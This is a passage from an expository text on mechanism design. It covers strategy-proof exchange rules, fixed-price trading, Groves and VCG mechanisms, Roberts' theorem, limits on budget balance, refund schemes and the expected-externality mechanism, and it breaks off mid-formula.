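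Zhou conjectured that with three or more agents, every efficient and strategy-proof rule has some agent who never receives anything. Kato and Ohseto (2002) found counterexamples with four or more agents, in which every agent can receive goods. These rules still give everything to one agent each time, though not always the same one.

Several theorems show that fairer rules are impossible. Serizawa extended Hurwicz's theorem to any number of agents and goods, for any family of preferences that includes the homothetic ones. Serizawa and Weymark (2002), in *Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees*, dropped individual rationality and asked only that every agent receive some minimum amount. However small the minimum, an efficient and strategy-proof rule must sometimes leave an agent with less. Momi (2011), in *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with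 many agents*, proved that such a rule cannot even guarantee that everyone always gets something. Momi also proved Zhou's conjecture for three agents, where every efficient and strategy-proof rule is either a dictatorship or of the kind that Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein described.

Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, goes further by showing that when there are at least as many goods as agents, every efficient and strategy-proof rule gives all the goods to one agent, though not necessarily the same agent each time. The proof needs enough goods to make one agent's bundle determine everyone else's, as it always does when there are only two agents. At an efficient allocation, one set of prices supports everyone's bundle, and with homothetic preferences these prices determine the proportions in which each agent holds the goods. If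 there are enough goods, one can choose preferences so that only one way of scaling these proportions adds up to the total supply.

### Trading at prices fixed in advance

A designer who wants agents to report honestly and rejects these winner-takes-all rules must give up efficiency. The simplest alternative is to fix the price beforehand, as with the price of 0.5 for the seller's object in the first section. Suppose one unit of $x$ always trades for one unit of $y$. Each agent reports how much it would like to trade at that price, and the smaller of the two amounts changes hands. If both want to buy the same good, they do not trade.

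With classical preferences, each agent's ranking of the possible amounts is single-peaked, so the rule is a case of Moulin's median rule with one fixed ballot at zero trade. If agent 1 in the market example has $a_1 = 0.5$ but reports 0.8, it sells only 0.2 units of $x$ for 0.2 units of $y$ under this rule. Its utility falls from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of rising to 0.63.

But the price is wrong for most pairs of preferences. Suppose agent 1's true value is 0.8 and agent 2's is 0.5. Agent 1 sells 0.2 units, although agent 2 would like to buy 0.5. If agent 1 then sold another 0.1 units for 0.2 units of $y$, its utility would rise from 0.61 to 0.63 and agent 2's from 0.40 to 0.42. The rule cannot permit this second trade, however, because agent 1 would then sell less in the first trade to get the better price in the second, even if its true value were 0.5.

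Barberà and Jackson showed that with more agents, strategy-proof exchange still means trading in a limited number of proportions that the designer sets in advance. They assumed that nobody may lose by taking part, that the rule treats agents alike and meets a weak continuity condition, and that it is non-bossy, meaning that an agent cannot change what others receive without changing what it receives itself. Tierney's *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange* (2021) describes these rules precisely for two goods and agents who start with equal bundles. With $n$ agents there are at most $n-1$ prices, and the one that applies depends on how many agents want to buy good $x$ at it. More buyers never lead to a lower price. An agent can therefore change the price only by switching between buying and selling, and it would then have to trade in the direction it didn't want.

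The agents on the smaller side of the market trade as much as they like, and those on the other side share that amount of trade. Suppose one agent wants to buy 0.3 units and two agents want to sell 0.4 and 0.1. The buyer gets 0.3. The rule sets a common cap for the sellers, here 0.2, so the first sells 0.2 and the second sells the full 0.1. Neither seller can gain by exaggerating how much it wants to sell. The second could sell more than 0.1 that way, but it doesn't want to.

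The rules can offer more prices when the group is larger, but Barberà and Jackson proved that the rules stay inefficient even in the limit as the economy grows. This holds even though a single agent usually has less influence on a market-clearing price in a larger market.

Goswami and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Antonio Nicolò that fixed-price trading is both strategy-proof and efficient if the agents want goods only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Economists call such preferences Leontief. When one agent has reached its ideal proportions, no further swap can benefit it, so a better price would not lead to more trade.

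### When one of the goods is money

Goswami and colleagues also studied preferences that are quasi-linear in one of the goods. In the two-good case, an agent's utility is $\theta\sqrt{x} + y$, where $\theta$ is private and $y$ serves as money. With two agents, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is still dictatorial, even though the escape described at the end of the previous section seems to be available. For three or more agents, they prove the same result with two extra conditions, non-bossiness and a mild form of continuity.

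The reason is easiest to see when every agent has some of both goods. Efficiency then determines how much $x$ each agent gets, whatever its share of $y$, and the amounts of $y$ work like payments. Strategy-proofness determines how each agent's payment must vary with its own report. In general, payments that satisfy this condition do not add up to the fixed total of $y$. The proof is more complicated when some agents run out of $y$, since they have none left to give up, but the conclusion is the same.

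## How does quasi-linear utility make truthful efficient choice possible?

In the exchange economy with a good that served as money, the agents had to share a fixed total of that good, and payments that reward honesty rarely add up to a fixed total. If money can instead enter or leave the group, and no agent ever runs out, quasi-linear utility is enough for a mechanism to be strategy-proof and always pick the efficient decision. William Vickrey described such a mechanism for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to other joint decisions in the early 1970s.

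Three agents must choose one of three projects, which they value as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 10 |

C is the efficient decision. But if the group picks the project with the highest total reported value, agent 1 can report 10 for A instead of 6. A's total then rises to 11, and agent 1 gets a project worth 6 to it instead of 4.

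### What the assumption does

Quasi-linear utility escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because only differences in value affect an agent's choices. Agent 1 will pay up to 2 more for A than for C, whatever C costs, and adding 10 to all three of its values would not change its preferences. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) therefore describes agents by these differences.

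When one agent pays another, the first loses as much utility as the second gains. Payments therefore don't affect which decision has the highest total value, so the designer can set them solely to give agents a reason to report truthfully.

Payments can also change which decision an agent prefers. An agent that receives 3 whenever the group picks C behaves as if it valued C at 3 more. A mechanism can therefore make an agent give the other agents' values as much weight as its own by paying it an amount equal to their total gain from the chosen decision.

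### Groves mechanisms

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) applied this idea to a firm with several plants. Each plant's profit depends on its own manager's decisions and on a decision by the head of the firm, such as how to divide a scarce resource. The head relies on the managers' reports, and a manager who cares only about his own plant may gain by misreporting. Groves first considered two familiar pay schemes. The head could pay a wage only to managers who act correctly, which requires knowing the correct action. Or the head could give everyone a share of the firm's total profit, which requires knowing only that total.

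Groves's own scheme gives managers the same incentive as profit sharing but needs no information beyond their reports. Each manager keeps his plant's profit and also receives the profits the other plants would make according to their managers' reports, minus an amount his report cannot affect. His income then rises and falls with the profit of the whole firm.

In the notation of the first section, a Groves mechanism picks a decision and charges payments according to

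$$f(v) \in \arg\max_a \sum_i v_i(a), \qquad p_i(v) = h_i(v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(f(v)) ,$$

where $h_i$ can be any function of the other agents' reports.

The proof that every such mechanism is strategy-proof takes a few lines. Suppose agent $i$'s true type is $v_i$ and the others report $v_{-i}$. If agent $i$'s report leads to decision $a$, its utility is

$$v_i(a) + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a) - h_i(v_{-i}) .$$

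Agent $i$ cannot affect the last term. The other two terms add up to the total value of $a$, using agent $i$'s true values and the others' reported values. If agent $i$ reports honestly, the mechanism picks the decision that maximises this total, so agent $i$ cannot gain by lying. This holds even if the other agents lie, because the argument uses only their reports.

### Paying for the harm to others

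The functions $h_i$ don't affect the incentive to report truthfully, but they can greatly change the size of the payments. If they are all zero, the mechanism in the example pays agent 1 the 6 that the others gain from C, and pays 7 each to agents 2 and 3. The payments total 20, while the project is worth only 10.

Clarke's choice avoids this by setting $h_i$ to the highest total value that the other agents could reach without agent $i$:

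$$p_i(v) = \max_b \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(f(v)) .$$

Each agent then pays for the loss it causes the others. The Groves mechanism with this payment rule is called the VCG mechanism, although Nisan and some other authors use that name for the whole Groves family.

Without agent 1, the other two would pick B, which is worth 7 to them. C is worth only 6 to them, so agent 1 pays the difference of 1. Without agent 2, the best total for agents 1 and 3 is 7, which they get from C, so agent 2 pays nothing. Agent 3 also pays nothing, because agents 1 and 2 would pick C without it. Each agent ends up with a utility of 3.

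If agent 1 reports 10 for A, the group picks A, which is worth only 1 to the others. Agent 1 then pays 7 − 1 = 6 for a project it values at 6, so its utility falls from 3 to 0. This loss of 3 equals the fall in the total value of the decision, from 10 to 7. A smaller exaggeration, such as reporting 8 for A, changes nothing, because C still wins and the payment is the same.

We can also treat the other agents' reports as setting a price for each project. The prices in the example are these.

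| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for agent 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Price for agent 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Price for agent 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

At these prices, every agent gains 3 from C and nothing from A or B, so each would choose C for the group. Nisan proves that every strategy-proof mechanism without lotteries works this way. An agent's own report cannot change the prices it faces, and the mechanism always picks the decision the agent likes best at those prices.

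Under Clarke's rule, no agent ever receives money. If no agent values any decision below zero, no agent who takes part ends up with negative utility. For a single item, the rule is Vickrey's second-price auction. If the bids are 10, 7 and 4, the highest bidder wins and pays 7, because without that bidder the item would have gone to someone who values it at 7.

The mechanism does not protect against collusion. If agent 2 reports 4 for B instead of 5, C still wins and agent 2 still pays nothing, but agent 1's payment falls from 1 to 0. Agent 1 could offer agent 2 half of that saving in return. The payments also need not sum to zero. When everyone reports truthfully, agent 1's payment of 1 leaves the group.

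### Why no other payments work

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that, if agents' values can be any numbers, only Groves mechanisms are strategy-proof and always make efficient decisions.

In the example, agents 2 and 3 together value A at 1 and C at 6. An efficient mechanism must therefore choose A over C exactly when agent 1's value for A exceeds its value for C by more than 5. Agent 1 prefers A when that difference in value exceeds the difference in price, so the price of A must be 5 higher than the price of C, as it is in the table. If the price difference were only 4, an agent 1 that valued A at 4.5 more than C would exaggerate to get A. The same reasoning applies to every pair of projects, so the designer can only raise or lower all three prices by the same amount, which is what $h_1$ does.

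Nisan's general proof relies on pairs of similar types. Suppose agent $i$ gets decision $a$ if its type is $v$ and decision $b$ if its type is $v'$, with the other reports held constant. If neither type gains by imitating the other, the prices must satisfy

$$v(b) - v(a) \;\le\; p_b - p_a \;\le\; v'(b) - v'(a) .$$

If $v$ and $v'$ are nearly identical, the two bounds in this inequality are almost equal, so they nearly fix the price difference. When the set of possible types has no gaps, a chain of such comparisons links every decision the agent can bring about, so the decision rule determines all the price differences.

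Groves mechanisms can remain the only truthful and efficient option even when agents' possible values are restricted. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that this holds whenever the possible types are smoothly connected, which includes every convex set of types, where any weighted average of two possible types is also possible. For example, a designer who knows that values are never negative, or that agents never value a larger amount of a good less than a smaller amount, still has only Groves mechanisms to choose from. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020) takes up the same question for groups that make a decision in each period while their private information changes.

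Gaps between the possible types give the designer more freedom, and Holmstrom gave an example. In the project choice, suppose that all values are whole numbers and that the mechanism breaks any tie against A. Agent 1's price for A could then be anything from 6 to 7, because no type has a value between those numbers and so none would gain by lying. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025) shows that when the possible types form separate connected pieces, payments must follow a Groves formula within each piece, but $h_i$ can differ between pieces. A seller can use this freedom to raise more revenue without giving up efficiency.

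Without such gaps, the VCG mechanism's weaknesses are hard to avoid. In *Multi-unit auctions*, Dobzinski and Nisan mention two, low revenue and the difficulty of computing the best decision. Because Green and Laffont's result rules out other efficient mechanisms, Dobzinski and Nisan look for ones that are only approximately efficient.

### Roberts' theorem

A designer who accepts inefficient decisions can use a wider family of rules, called affine maximisers. Each agent has a fixed weight $w_i$ that is zero or positive, with at least one above zero, and each decision has a fixed bonus $c_a$. The rule picks

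$$f(v) \in \arg\max_a \Big[\, \sum_i w_i v_i(a) + c_a \Big] .$$

Payments can make honesty the best policy here too. An agent with a positive weight pays

$$p_i(v) = h_i(v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{w_j}{w_i}\, v_j(f(v)) - \frac{c_{f(v)}}{w_i} ,$$

and its utility, multiplied by $w_i$, then equals the sum that the rule maximises, minus a term it cannot affect. The VCG mechanism is the case with equal weights and no bonuses.

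Carbajal and colleagues suggest that the bonus can represent social values that the agents' own preferences leave out, such as the welfare of future generations. Suppose project B would benefit people who aren't yet born, so the designer gives it a bonus of 4. B then scores 11 against 10 for C and wins. With payments like Clarke's, agent 2 pays 1, because without its report C would have won by 7 to 6.

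Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that payments can make a rule strategy-proof only if it is an affine maximiser, provided that there are at least three decisions, agents may have any values for them, and the rule picks each decision for at least one list of types. This statement of the theorem is from Mishra and Sen (2010), *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*.

Mishra and Sen call this the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for quasi-linear utility. Both theorems need at least three options, all of which the rule can pick, and neither covers rules that use chance. Without money and with unrestricted rankings, only dictatorships are strategy-proof. With quasi-linear utility, a dictatorship is the affine maximiser that gives all the weight to one agent, but the designer can also divide the weight among agents in any proportion. Equal weights give the efficient decision, so quasi-linear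 utility makes truthful efficient choice possible.

### Where the weights come from

Mishra and Sen first prove the theorem for neutral rules, which treat all decisions alike and so have no bonuses. The proof starts from the fact that, under strategy-proofness, if one agent changes its report and the choice moves from $a$ to $b$, the agent's reported value for $b$ must have risen at least as much as its reported value for $a$. So if every agent raises its value for $a$ by more than its value for any other decision, the choice stays at $a$. This property has the same role as monotonicity in Reny's proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

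Each decision gives a list of values, one for each agent, such as (6, 0, 1) for project A. Mishra and Sen show that a neutral strategy-proof rule picks the decision whose list is highest in a fixed ranking of all such lists. Adding the same number to an agent's value in two lists does not change which ranks higher, because only differences in value affect the agent's preferences. The ranking of two lists therefore depends only on how much each agent gains or loses in moving from one to the other.

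We call a set of gains and losses acceptable if it leads to a list that ranks at least as high as the original. Two acceptable changes in a row make another acceptable change, and for any change, either it or its reverse is acceptable. The ranking also has no sudden jumps. The acceptable changes therefore fill exactly half of the space of possible changes, on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is $\sum_i w_i d_i = 0$, where $d_i$ is agent $i$'s gain and $w_i$ is that agent's weight. No weight is negative, because a change that benefits everyone must be acceptable.

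The theorem excludes some attractive rules, such as picking the decision that gives the worst-off agent the highest value. Suppose agent 2 values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 10. If agent 1 values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0, the rule picks $a$. If agent 1 adds 100 to both values, its preferences are the same but the rule picks $b$. Agent 1 will report truthfully in both cases only if it is indifferent between the two outcomes, so $a$ must cost it exactly 1 more than $b$. But if agent 1 values $a$ at 1.5 instead, $a$ must cost 1.5 more. The prices agent 1 faces cannot depend on its own report, so no payments make this rule truthful.

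### When other rules are possible

Roberts' theorem, like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, fails when there are only two possible decisions. A majority vote between two decisions is strategy-proof, but it is not an affine maximiser because its outcome does not depend on how strongly each agent prefers one to the other.

Other rules become possible when a single number describes each agent's type, as in an auction where bidders care only about whether they win. Nisan shows that a rule is then strategy-proof if a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser and each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. For example, an auctioneer could sell to the first of two bidders whenever the square of her bid exceeds the other bid. If the second bidder bids 9, the first wins with any bid above 3 and pays 3.

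Limits on the agents' values can matter even with three decisions. Mishra and Sen give an example with two agents whose values all lie between 0 and 1. The rule subtracts 1.5 from the total value of $a$ and then picks the decision with the highest total, except that $c$ always wins if agent 1 values it at least 0.5 more than $b$. Agent 2's preference for $b$ therefore counts fully if agent 1 prefers $c$ to $b$ by less than 0.5 but not at all if the difference is 0.5 or more, which no fixed weights can reproduce. The rule is strategy-proof because the bounds on values prevent $a$ from winning when the exception applies. If the rule must also be neutral, Mishra and Sen show that only weighted sums remain, even when values are bounded.

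Carbajal and colleagues corrected a detail in the original theorem, which stated that every affine maximiser can be made strategy-proof. Suppose agent 1 has all the weight, and the rule breaks ties in agent 1's preferences by picking the tied option that agent 2 likes least. This rule is an affine maximiser, but agent 2 can gain by lying. The rule for breaking ties must also be strategy-proof, as it is in a serial dictatorship.

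### The price of the assumption

Quasi-linear utility excludes income effects, and the proof for Groves mechanisms depends on this. If agent 1 would value A at 10 instead of 6 when it was richer by 20, a mechanism whose $h_1$ paid it 20 would raise A's total to 11 and make A the efficient decision. The choice would then depend on the size of $h_1$.

The proof also fails when bidders have limited budgets. A bidder who values an item at 10 but has only 6 in cash cannot safely report 10 in a second-price auction, because a rival bid of 7 would leave him owing more than he has. If he bids 6, the rival wins the item despite valuing it less. Ma and colleagues add cases in which agents pay later, or pay in points they cannot easily spend elsewhere.

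Agents with quasi-linear utility are also risk-neutral about money, so they value an even chance of receiving 10 or nothing at exactly 5. The VCG mechanism works without risk neutrality. Honesty is still best if an agent's utility is any increasing function of its value minus its payment, because such a function ranks the outcomes in the same order. Risk attitudes matter when honesty is best only on average, as in some mechanisms that use lotteries and in Bayesian incentive compatible ones.

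Finally, total value measures what agents would pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as on how much they care. Suppose agent 1 becomes rich and would now pay three times as much for each project, so its values are 18, 0 and 12. A's total is then 19 and C's is 18, so the efficient decision is A, which is worth nothing to agent 2. Agent 1 could afford to compensate agents 2 and 3, but under the VCG mechanism none of the 6 it pays goes to them.

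If the designer gave agent 1 a weight of one third, C would win again and the mechanism would stay strategy-proof. But the weights in an affine maximiser cannot depend on the reports, so the designer would have to know in advance how much less a unit of money matters to agent 1.

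## Can the payments be made to balance?

In the project example, the VCG mechanism collects 1 from agent 1, and the group loses that money. The group would keep it if the payments always summed to zero. But Green and Laffont proved in a 1979 book that if agents may have any values, no efficient and strategy-proof mechanism balances its budget for every list of types. This holds even though each $h_i$ in Groves's formula can be any function of the other agents' reports.

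### Why the payments cannot always sum to zero

The proof is easiest to follow with two agents. Let $W(v_1, v_2)$ be the total value of the efficient decision. Under Groves's formula, the two payments add up to

$$p_1 + p_2 = h_1(v_2) + h_2(v_1) - W(v_1, v_2) .$$

This is zero in every case only if $W$ splits into a function of agent 1's type plus a function of agent 2's. A given change in agent 1's type would then change $W$ by the same amount whatever agent 2's type was.

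The table shows $W$, the gain from trade between a seller and a buyer, when each trader has two possible values.

| | Seller's value 0.1 | Seller's value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Buyer's value 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

When the buyer's value rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain from trade rises by 0.6 if the seller's value is 0.1 but only by 0.3 if it is 0.5. The payments can balance only if these increases are equal, but they differ by $0.7 - 0.1 - 0.3 + 0 = 0.3$. So whatever functions the designer picks, the sum of the payments differs from zero by at least 0.075, a quarter of 0.3, in at least one of the four cases. Other payments cannot help, because by Holmstrom's theorem only Groves mechanisms are both efficient and strategy-proof when values can lie anywhere in an interval.

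With $n$ agents, the payments balance only if

$$(n-1)\,W(v) = \sum_i h_i(v_{-i}) .$$

To test this, we choose two possible types for each agent. We add $W$ for every list of types in which an even number of agents have their second type, and subtract it for every other list. Each $h_i$ cancels out because it doesn't change when only agent $i$'s type changes, so the result must be zero if the payments balance. Suppose three residents may each value a bridge at anything from −3 to 1, and we test the values 1 and −3. Building the bridge is efficient only if all three value it at 1, so $W$ is 3 in that case and zero in the other seven. The test gives 3, so the payments cannot balance.

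The proof fails if the designer already knows one agent's type. That agent has nothing to report, so its payment can depend on the others' reports in any way, and it can receive whatever they pay. In an ordinary auction, a seller with a known value is such an agent.

### The subsidy that trade needs

In two-person trade, the VCG mechanism runs a deficit. When the two trade, the buyer pays $s$, the object's value to the seller, because he would have kept it if she were absent. The seller receives $b$, its value to the buyer, because she could not have got it without him. If $s = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, the buyer pays 0.2, the seller receives 0.8, and an outsider must supply the other 0.6.

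When trade occurs, the deficit is $b - s$, the whole gain from trade. If both values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the deficit averages 1/6, counting cases without trade as zero. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, had already noticed the problem in a larger market, where a public marketing agency buys from suppliers and sells to purchasers. If the agency's prices give traders an incentive to report their values honestly, it pays out more than it takes in.

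The subsidy cannot be any smaller if nobody is to lose by taking part. To shrink it, the designer would have to charge the buyer an extra amount that depends only on the seller's report. The designer therefore could not exempt a buyer who values the object at 0, and since that buyer doesn't get the object, any charge would leave him worse off than staying away. The same reasoning applies to a seller who values the object at 1. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) cites a general version of this result by Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry. Among efficient, strategy-proof mechanisms in which nobody ever loses by taking part, the VCG mechanism collects the most money.

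If the designer could force both traders to take part, charging each of them 1/12 to enter would cover the average subsidy. The budget would still not balance in every case, because the designer would keep 1/6 whenever there was no trade and would be 0.43 short in the example.

### How often mechanisms fail

The argument so far shows only that the payments of an efficient, strategy-proof mechanism must fail to balance for some preferences, which would matter little if such cases were rare. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that when utility is quasi-linear, any strategy-proof mechanism gives Pareto-inefficient outcomes at almost every combination of preferences. Burnt money counts as a loss here, since the agents would all be better off sharing it.

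Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the result beyond quasi-linear utility. They call an economy indecomposable if its members cannot be divided into groups whose interests never conflict. In such an economy, every continuous strategy-proof mechanism is inefficient on an open and dense set of preference combinations. Because the set is dense, there is a failure arbitrarily close to any combination, and because it is open, a small enough change in preferences never removes a failure. The theorem covers exchange economies with any number of people and goods, as well as the cases Hurwicz and Walker consider with public goods and other effects of one person's choices on another.

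The theorem doesn't establish how large the losses are. It also applies only to continuous mechanisms, in which a small change in the reports leads to a small change in the outcome. Selling an indivisible object at a fixed price of 0.5 is not continuous, because the object either changes hands or doesn't. It is strategy-proof and balanced, and it misses a worthwhile trade only when the buyer's and seller's values lie on the same side of 0.5 and the buyer's is higher. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that happens a quarter of the time.

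Tierney (2016), in *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules*, instead asked how often someone can gain by lying if the rule is always efficient. In a large set of quasi-linear economies, every efficient rule can be manipulated at preferences arbitrarily close to any given combination. For a typical economy outside that set, some efficient rules cannot be manipulated in that economy or in those very close to it.

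### Ignoring one agent's values

A group can balance its payments exactly by having one member receive them, as the seller does in an ordinary auction. Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, call this member the sink. The mechanism ignores the sink's values, runs VCG among the other agents, and gives the sink everything they pay.

In the project example, suppose agent 3 is the sink. Agents 1 and 2 together value A at 6, B at 5 and C at 7, so the mechanism picks C, which is efficient. Agents 1 and 2 each pay 2, and agent 3 receives the 4. If agent 1 is the sink instead, agents 2 and 3 choose B, which has a total value of 7 to the group, compared with 10 for C.

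Nath and Sandholm proved that any strategy-proof and balanced mechanism has at least one sink if it does not use chance, it treats all decisions alike, and agents' values can lie anywhere in an open interval of width $M$. The neutral version of Roberts' theorem implies that such a mechanism must pick the decision with the highest weighted sum of values. If every agent had a positive weight, the test from the two-agent proof would rule out balance, so at least one agent must have a weight of zero.

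Ignoring the sink can lower the total value by at most $M$, because the other agents pick what is best for them. Nath and Sandholm measure the loss as a share of $nM$, the number of agents times the width of the range, so the worst case is $1/n$, or 1% for a group of 100. No other mechanism of this kind does better. Allowing some money to leave the group doesn't help much. If values are unrestricted, even a mechanism that minimises a weighted sum of the lost value and the imbalance has a worst case that falls no faster than $1/n$.

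Choosing the sink at random is fairer and can reduce the loss. With two possible decisions, the worst expected loss is about $1/(2n)$, half that of a fixed sink. With more decisions than agents, no method of drawing a single sink improves on $1/n$. Agents could lie to affect who collects the money if the sink were chosen because its values could not have changed the decision, even though ignoring such an agent causes no loss.

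Other lotteries may do better, although nobody has a general description of them. For two agents and two decisions, a fixed sink can lose $M$ in the worst case and a randomly chosen sink loses at least $M/2$. Nath and Sandholm searched by computer all balanced and strategy-proof lotteries for a finite grid of values. The best lottery's loss was above $0.2M$ on fine grids and seemed to level off well below $0.5M$. When the list of types is finite and the number of agents is fixed, linear programming can find the best lottery quickly (Conitzer 2026, *Open problem*). It is not known whether a fast method also exists for deterministic mechanisms, which many real users would insist on.

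Nath and Sandholm also tested the random sink on people's ratings of films and jokes, using groups of 10 to 210 people. The average loss was about 5 times smaller than the worst-case bound in the smallest groups and almost 100 times smaller in the largest. The film data are weak evidence, though, because the average user had rated only about 144 of more than 27,000 films. Nath and Sandholm filled the gaps with random draws from other people's ratings of the same film, so the simulated groups lack many of the shared and opposed tastes that real groups have.

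### Handing back most of the money

A group that puts the right decision first can keep VCG and try to return the payments. Suppose four agents value an item at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The first agent wins and pays 8. If the group shared the 8 equally, each agent would get 2, but the second agent could raise its share to 2.25 by bidding 9. To prevent this, an agent's refund must not depend on its own report.

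Cavallo's solution calculates, for each agent, the smallest amount that VCG could collect given the other agents' reports, and refunds that agent $1/n$ of it. For a single item, the refund is $1/n$ of the second-highest bid among the others. The agents with values of 10 and 8 therefore get 5/4 each, and the other two get 8/4 each. The refunds total 6.5, or 81% of the payment of 8. In another of Cavallo's examples, with two goods and three agents, the refunds are 88% of the payments and raise the group's total utility from 2 to 11.67.

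How much the refund rule returns depends on the bids. If the third-highest bid is zero, the rule leaves a share of $2/n$ unreturned, which is 20% with ten agents. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for the rule that returns the largest share in the worst case. For a single item, their rule leaves at most

$$\frac{n-1}{2^{\,n-1}-1}$$

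of the payment unreturned. With five agents, each agent's refund is 11/45 of the second-highest bid among the others, minus 1/9 of the third-highest, plus 1/15 of the fourth-highest.

*Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design* (Guo, 2010) compares the two rules. The last two columns of the table give the average amount left over when values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

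| Agents | Largest share left over, Cavallo | Largest share left over, Guo and Conitzer | Average left over, Cavallo | Average left over, Guo and Conitzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 40% | 26.7% | 0.067 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.76% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.004% | 0.005 | 0.00002 |

Cavallo's rule does better on average than Guo and Conitzer's in groups of four to six, because theirs gives up some average performance to protect against the worst case. With eight or more agents, Guo and Conitzer's rule does better both on average and in the worst case. Guo also shows that no other refund rule, linear or not, does better in the worst case without running a deficit.

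These results depend on what the designer knows about the agents' values. In an auction for one item, the designer knows that nobody cares which of the other agents wins. The designer knows nothing like this in the project example, where agents may put any value from zero upwards on each project. Agents 2 and 3 together prefer B. If agent 1 reported 5 for B and nothing for A or C, B would win, and it would still win without any one of the three agents, so nobody would pay anything. Agent 1's refund cannot depend on its own report, so the group must be able to afford the refund even in that case, which means it must be zero. Cavallo proves that every agent's refund must be zero when values are unrestricted. The group therefore cannot get back the 1 that agent 1 pays.

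Yes-or-no decisions about a public project fall somewhere in between. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the refund rule with the best worst case is known for three agents, and that another rule becomes optimal as the group grows without limit but is not optimal for small groups. Much of the newer work uses computers to search for refund rules. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, applies language models to refunds in auctions of several identical items.

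Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, criticises Cavallo, and Guo and Conitzer, for measuring success by the share of the auction payment that is returned. That payment can be far smaller than the value the items create, so even a large share of it may be a trivial sum. Moulin instead compares the unreturned money with the total value of the efficient decision. For one item, both measures give the same optimal rule and worst-case formula.

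When there are several identical items and each agent wants only one, the worst-case waste can depend on whether agents may lose by taking part. If there is one item fewer than there are agents and nobody may lose, VCG wastes the whole value in the worst case, and no other efficient and strategy-proof mechanism does better. If agents may lose, one such mechanism wastes at most 2.7% of the value with seven agents and six items.

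Moulin also describes a simple alternative that isn't always efficient. It gives one agent an item, auctions the remaining items among the others, and gives the first agent the proceeds. The budget balances, nobody loses by taking part, and with six items the group never loses more than a sixth of the possible value. When participation is voluntary, a group can therefore lose much less by accepting a few inefficient allocations than by always choosing the efficient one and discarding the payments.

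### Balance with Bayesian incentives

All these compromises keep strategy-proofness. If the designer instead requires only that honesty be best on average, a mechanism can be efficient and balance its payments exactly. Kenneth Arrow published such a mechanism in 1979, as did Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. Economists often call it the expected-externality mechanism, because it pays each agent for the average effect of its report on the others. It assumes that the agents' types are independent of each other, and that the designer and all the agents agree on how likely each type is.

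Let $t_i(v_i)$ be the total value that the other agents would get, on average over their possible types, if agent $i$ reported $v_i$ and the mechanism picked the efficient decision:

$$t_i(v_i) = \mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} v_j\big(f(v_i, v_{-i})\big)\Big] .$$

The mechanism gives agent $i$ this amount and collects it in equal shares from everyone else, so agent $i$ pays

$$p_i(v) = -\,t_i(v_i) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} t_j(v_j) .$$

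Whatever one agent receives, the others pay, so the payments sum to zero for every list of reports, whether honest or not.

To see why honesty is best on average, suppose that agent $i$ has type $v_i$, reports $v_i'$ and expects the others to be honest. Its expected value from the decision plus its receipt $t_i(v_i')$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\Big[v_i\big(f(v_i', v_{-i})\big) + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j\big(f(v_i', v_{-i})\big)\Big] ,$$

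and its share of the other agents' receipts does not depend on its report. The expression in brackets is the true total value of the decision. An honest report makes the mechanism pick the decision that maximises this total for every $v_{-i}$, so it also maximises the average.

Here the other agents can share the cost of agent $i$'s reward without affecting their own incentives, because $t_i(v_i)$ depends only on agent $i$'s report. In a Groves mechanism, the reward depends on everyone's reports, so each of the other agents would influence a payment it had to help fund.

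### Why someone refuses to trade

Suppose the seller and the buyer use this mechanism and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer reports $b$, the seller gives up the object when $s < b$, which costs her $b^2/2$ on average, so $t_B(b) = -b^2/2$. If the seller reports $s$, the buyer gets the object when $b > s$, which is worth $(1 - s^2)/2$ to him on average, so $t_S(s) = (1-s^2)/2$. The buyer therefore pays the seller

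$$\frac{b^2}{2} + \frac{1 - s^2}{2} ,$$

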